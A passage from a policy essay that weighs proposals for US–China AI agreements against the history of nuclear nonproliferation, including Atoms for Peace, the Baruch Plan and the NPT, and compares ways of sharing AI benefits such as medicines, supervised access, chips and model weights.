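The best direct evidence of Chinese attitudes comes from Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published by Townhall in May 2026, he describes recent meetings in Beijing with Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists. When he reminded one of them that even after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years to work towards coordinating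 on nuclear weapons, the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

This is one remark by an unnamed person, and Beall does not say what the speaker meant. But it suggests that while Americans remember Cold War arms control as having kept the peace, a Chinese official may remember that the Soviet Union, one of the two parties, ceased to exist. Beall also reports that his hosts complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing power, and blacklists, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

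Beall took this as a sign that American pressure was working. He proposes a "competition floor", above which America would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI. His plan would give China much less than Aschenbrenner's, but it would also require far less trust, because China would not have to renounce anything or rely on American generosity.

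Beijing's public signals match the complaints. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The United States and China had just agreed to resume talks after a two-year halt. Thorbecke thinks they should keep extreme risks out of their economic dispute and avoid a package deal. Aschenbrenner's offer is a package deal, as is any exchange of chips for restraint.

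China has accepted a rule about AI when the rule applied equally to both sides. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to admit that it was behind or give up a programme it valued. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes this agreement as its starting point.

The wider offer would be easier for a country like the United Arab Emirates to accept. The Emirates could not realistically win a race to superintelligence, so in the terms of the example, its chance of success if it refused is close to zero, and even a doubtful American promise might be worth having. It also has no claim to lead the world and already relies on American technology. It would still have trouble punishing a broken promise. It could threaten to buy from China instead while China remained a serious competitor, but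 not after a complete American victory.

### Sharing benefits with a dictatorship

Aschenbrenner would promise the Chinese government noninterference and a share of the benefits, even though he accuses the Communist Party of putting a million Uyghurs in camps, crushing a free Hong Kong and spying on its own people. Situational Awareness also describes what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Millions of robot police could control the population, AIs could test each citizen for disloyalty, and a perfectly obedient army would end the risk of a coup. Past dictatorships always fell eventually, but Aschenbrenner thinks one with superintelligence might not.

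Aschenbrenner's reasons for valuing democracy sharpen the conflict. He says he believes in freedom because he does not know what the right values are, and wants societies to be free to experiment and correct their mistakes. A secure Chinese dictatorship would deny that chance to more than a billion people. The limits on AI might keep the dictatorship from getting the most dangerous military systems, but tools of repression are hard to separate from civilian ones. A hospital and a secret police force can use the same software to translate speech or recognise faces. The wider offer at least restricts dual-use applications, but the essay's China offer does not mention them.

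Aschenbrenner's best defence is that the alternatives could kill far more people than the deal would leave oppressed. Without a deal, America could try to overthrow a nuclear-armed government, or leave it cornered when it had most reason to attack. He told Patel that America would be very scared of a breakneck race at the end even if it were winning. A deal could also give ordinary Chinese people better medicines and higher incomes. These are serious reasons to leave the Chinese government in place, but weaker reasons to give it any technology that would help it stay in power forever. A careful version of the offer would name the tools America would withhold.

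Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a more openly political bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries that supported its strategy "to promote democracy". The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the benefits. Amodei hoped this could, at best, lead to an "eternal 1991". He too compared the idea to Atoms for Peace.

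Amodei's version avoids some of the moral conflict because it uses the benefits to spread democracy, but that would also make it harder for Beijing to accept. Aschenbrenner at least offers to leave the Communist Party alone, while Amodei's coalition has a political programme that threatens it. 1991 was also the year the Soviet Union collapsed, which is the outcome Beall's Chinese counterpart had in mind, or close to it.

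The physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes Amodei's plan in *The Hopium Wars*, thinks both men misunderstand the race. He argues that if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly try too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. Whoever finished first would then lose along with everyone else, so America would not have the dominance that its promises to China assume.

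Tegmark proposes that each country allow "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular goals, and ban AGI until its makers can give numerical guarantees of safety. His model is the nuclear industry, where regulators want the risk of a meltdown below 0.0001% a year. He thinks America and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and could later press other countries to follow. Under this plan, neither country would have to accept second place or trust the other to be generous.

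Tegmark's plan is weakest if one government decides that it can control AGI after all. That government would then have the same reason to break out that Aschenbrenner describes, and a national safety standard would not stop the government that wrote it. Someone who thinks AGI will probably escape control should still prefer Tegmark's plan, while someone who thinks AGI can be controlled and fears a permanent dictatorship has more reason to want a democratic lead.

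RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, has suggested preparing for several of these outcomes at once. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises RAND's 2026 strategy in *Import AI 473*. RAND thinks nobody yet knows whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether countries can restrain themselves, so America should spend money now to keep its options open. Its recommendations include investing in benefit sharing and building technology to verify possible agreements. The strategies it considers include American dominance and a consortium, with China as a member, that would develop superintelligence with pooled computing power and shared governance.

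Benefit sharing and verification would both help a president who later wanted to make Aschenbrenner's offer. Years of reliable deliveries would give Beijing some evidence that America keeps its promises, and tested inspection tools would make the idea of enforcement by AI more concrete. But Clark thinks current American policy looks more like another strategy on RAND's list, "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. He compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

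## Whether Atoms for Peace is a sound precedent

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for both offers is American nuclear policy. In his account, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully, they accepted limits on the spread of weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement. Situational Awareness calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". The bargain has a fairly good record with countries that had no bomb. But it did not stop the Soviet Union or China from building one, and a precedent for the China offer would have to involve a rival like them.

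### How the nuclear bargain came about

The first American offer was the Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. Once the system was working, America would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first and feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. It declined to support the plan in December 1946 and tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

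President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace on 8 December 1953, after the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended. He thought nuclear power would spread anyway and that sharing it under strict rules was safer, according to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

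The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned the exchange into law. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) because they tested a weapon before 1967. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers pledge to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

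The nuclear powers have kept that pledge only in part. By Hecker's figures, the American stockpile peaked at 31,000 weapons in the 1960s and stood at about 5,200 in January 2026. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed warheads expired this year. Aschenbrenner's wider offer contains no such pledge, and nothing in it suggests that America might one day give up superintelligence.

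In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to know how much the NPT limited their spread, because countries that don't want a bomb lose little by signing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

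### What happened with rivals

Mao Zedong dismissed Atoms for Peace as imperialist propaganda. He already had help from the Soviet Union, whose leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised assistance with a Chinese bomb. Moscow withdrew that help when the two countries fell out in the late 1950s, and China carried on alone. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992, and the treaty let it keep its arsenal.

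America dealt with the Soviet Union through arms control, in which both sides accepted limits and kept enough weapons to deter an attack. In a footnote in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner credits the arms control of the 1980s with substantial cuts. By his own account, then, trading civilian help for nonproliferation was not the only approach that worked. He rejects arms control for AI because he thinks any such balance would be unstable, but that is a claim about AI that the nuclear record doesn't settle.

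The precedent fits the wider offer much better. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates, Aschenbrenner's own example of a second-tier country, agreed not to make nuclear fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. Cleary notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that making fuel can bring a country very close to having a bomb. A government that accepted those terms might also forgo training the most powerful AI models in return for access to American ones. But Taiwan was only the second to accept these terms, known as the "Gold Standard". The United States had 23 other nuclear cooperation agreements in early 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015). These generally restrict fuel-making and require American consent before the recipient passes anything on.

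The Baruch Plan is the closer parallel for China, since America made that offer to its main rival when no other country had nuclear weapons. The offer was also more generous than Aschenbrenner's, because America would eventually have given up its own weapons. Stalin rejected it anyway, and America did not use its monopoly to stop him from building a bomb.

Aschenbrenner could reply that America's nuclear monopoly in 1946 was weak. America had only a handful of bombs, the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and Soviet spies had already taken secrets from Los Alamos. Stalin could expect to catch up, whereas Aschenbrenner's offer would come when China could no longer expect to. That difference is real, but it means the China offer has no precedent, because no great power has ever faced the choice he describes. The Soviet case also shows how much an American lead depends on keeping secrets.

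China's present attitude to nuclear talks is not encouraging either. Hecker puts its arsenal at perhaps 600 weapons, about a ninth of America's, and China refuses three-way negotiations with Washington and Moscow. It argues that "one should not ask the restrained to do more". The Soviet Union similarly demanded in 1946 that the stronger side move first.

### Cooperation with China after it had the bomb

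Hecker describes a more modest kind of nuclear cooperation, which required China to give up very little. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without permission. American officials refused, saying the NPT did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. An AI deal could face the same difficulty, because a method for keeping a powerful system under control also makes that system more useful to its owner.

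From 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese specialists to measure and keep track of nuclear material. Hecker writes that those specialists laid the foundation of China's own inspection system. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a formal exchange in the mid-1990s, and in June 1998 the Americans helped demonstrate a complete system for protecting nuclear material in Beijing. But in 1994, ten years after the training began, China was still giving nuclear assistance to Iran and Pakistan.

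The exchange ended in 1999 after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets through espionage, but had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. Beijing later required a letter stating that the past work had been legal and mutually beneficial before it would resume the exchange. The Bush administration could accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The exchange between the weapons laboratories never resumed, although work with China's civilian institutes did.

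Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He helped to run it, so he has a stake in that judgement, and he admits that the Americans could no longer see what was happening at the military sites after 1999. His account still weakens the case for waiting. China accepted help with safety when it was far behind and nobody was asking it to disarm. The cooperation collapsed over spying, which Aschenbrenner expects throughout the AI race.

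### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

On 18 May 1974, India conducted its first nuclear test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai. Canada had supplied the reactor, and America had supplied the heavy water. The IAEA did not inspect CIRUS because the agency's inspection system did not yet exist when the countries made the deal.

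The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that India was part of a pattern. He studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

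Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reaches a more reassuring conclusion by counting power reactors instead of agreements. In the first row of the table, a country has an energy programme only if it was operating a power reactor. The other rows also include countries that were building one.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
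|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, working reactors only | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The second row is only weak evidence against Miller, because 0.51% of 780 country-years is about four weapons programmes. After adjusting for wealth and industrial capacity, he estimates that an energy programme raises the odds of seeking a bomb by 40%, but he cannot distinguish that effect from zero. Industrial capacity raises those odds about sevenfold. With so few cases, the data can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and Miller grants that his tests have limited statistical power.

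Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from what they count. Fuhrmann includes research reactors, training, and agreements that never led to a power station. Miller leaves out research reactors, including the one that made India's plutonium. Both could be right, since knowledge and small reactors may make a bomb easier to build, while a large power industry gives foreign suppliers leverage over the country that depends on them.

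When Taiwanese officials discussed American pressure over their nuclear programme in 1977, most said Taiwan had to give way, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and America controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power programme, but by 1963 its officials had found that reactors running on enriched American uranium made more financial sense. America kept the price of enriched uranium low partly to steer countries towards such reactors, which came with inspections.

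Taiwan and South Korea faced pressure over security as well as fuel. They relied on American protection, and Miller says threats to withdraw it played a key role. But the United States did not always keep up its pressure. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other priorities got in the way.

The rules that gave America this influence were also much stricter than those of 1953. The United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites only in 1978, and the main group of supplier countries followed in 1992. If AI follows the same sequence, with generous help first and thorough inspection decades later, some country will probably repeat what India did.

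### Why AI is harder to share safely

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the accounts should show if any is missing. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Situational Awareness warns that a country that stole an automated AI researcher this way could launch its own intelligence explosion.

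Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate in the nuclear case. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Getting from one to the other takes an enrichment plant, which inspectors know to look for. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, treats the overlap between civilian and military uses as a constraint on arms control that varies by technology. Advanced AI is close to the worst case, because a general model that designs a vaccine could help design a pathogen in the next conversation, with no equivalent of an enrichment plant for inspectors to find.

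A country would also give up more by renouncing superintelligence than by renouncing the bomb. Sweden could give up nuclear weapons and still have all the nuclear electricity it wanted. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, superintelligence is the source of both military power and economic growth, so a country that renounced it would depend on America for both.

### Three ways to share the benefits

Much of the risk depends on what form the shared benefits take, which Aschenbrenner leaves open. America could share finished products, let other countries use AI on servers it controls, or hand over the technology itself, such as chips or model weights. Chips and weights carry different dangers, so they need separate assessment.

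| What America shares | What the recipient gains | What America can take back | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, such as medicines | Better health or cheaper goods, but little AI capability | Future deliveries | Some products have military uses |
| Supervised access on American servers | A general tool for science, business and government | Access, almost at once | Users disguise harmful work or train a rival model on the answers |
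| Chips | Computing power under its own control | Spare parts and future sales | The recipient trains or runs military AI |
| Model weights | The full system, which it can copy and alter | Nothing | Permanent spread, including to thieves |

Medicines are the safest thing to share, and they would be worth having even if the deal later collapsed. But America would choose which diseases to work on, and the recipient's scientists might learn little. If growth in the leading countries reached the rates Aschenbrenner expects, medicines would not keep other countries from falling far behind.

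Supervised access is the closest equivalent to the fuel supplies that gave America its influence over Taiwan. It would let a hospital or university use a powerful model without holding a copy. If America priced it cheaply, it could make a national AI project look like a waste of money, as enriched uranium did in Sweden. But an American company or agency would see what foreign ministries and laboratories were asking. It would also see only what happened on its own servers, so it would miss a secret project elsewhere. Israel, Iraq and North Korea all pursued the bomb without a civilian power programme for outsiders to watch.

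Recipients would also worry that America might cut them off for reasons unrelated to the deal. Nuclear diplomats answered a similar fear with fuel banks, which hold low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply for non-commercial reasons. An AI equivalent might be a data centre in a neutral country that kept the service running unless both sides agreed that the recipient had broken the rules. This would reassure recipients, but it would also create another copy of the weights for spies to steal.

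Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material, because inspectors can count them and they eventually wear out. America could supply them in stages and stop if the recipient broke the agreement. Model weights are more like a bomb design, because America couldn't get them back by imposing sanctions later. A small model that could do one medical task might be safe to give away, but handing over a general superintelligence would defeat the purpose of a nonproliferation deal.

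The Emirates might reasonably accept medicines and supervised access. China would have more reason to refuse an arrangement that let Washington switch off part of its economy, and would probably ask instead for chips or model weights, the benefits America could least safely give.
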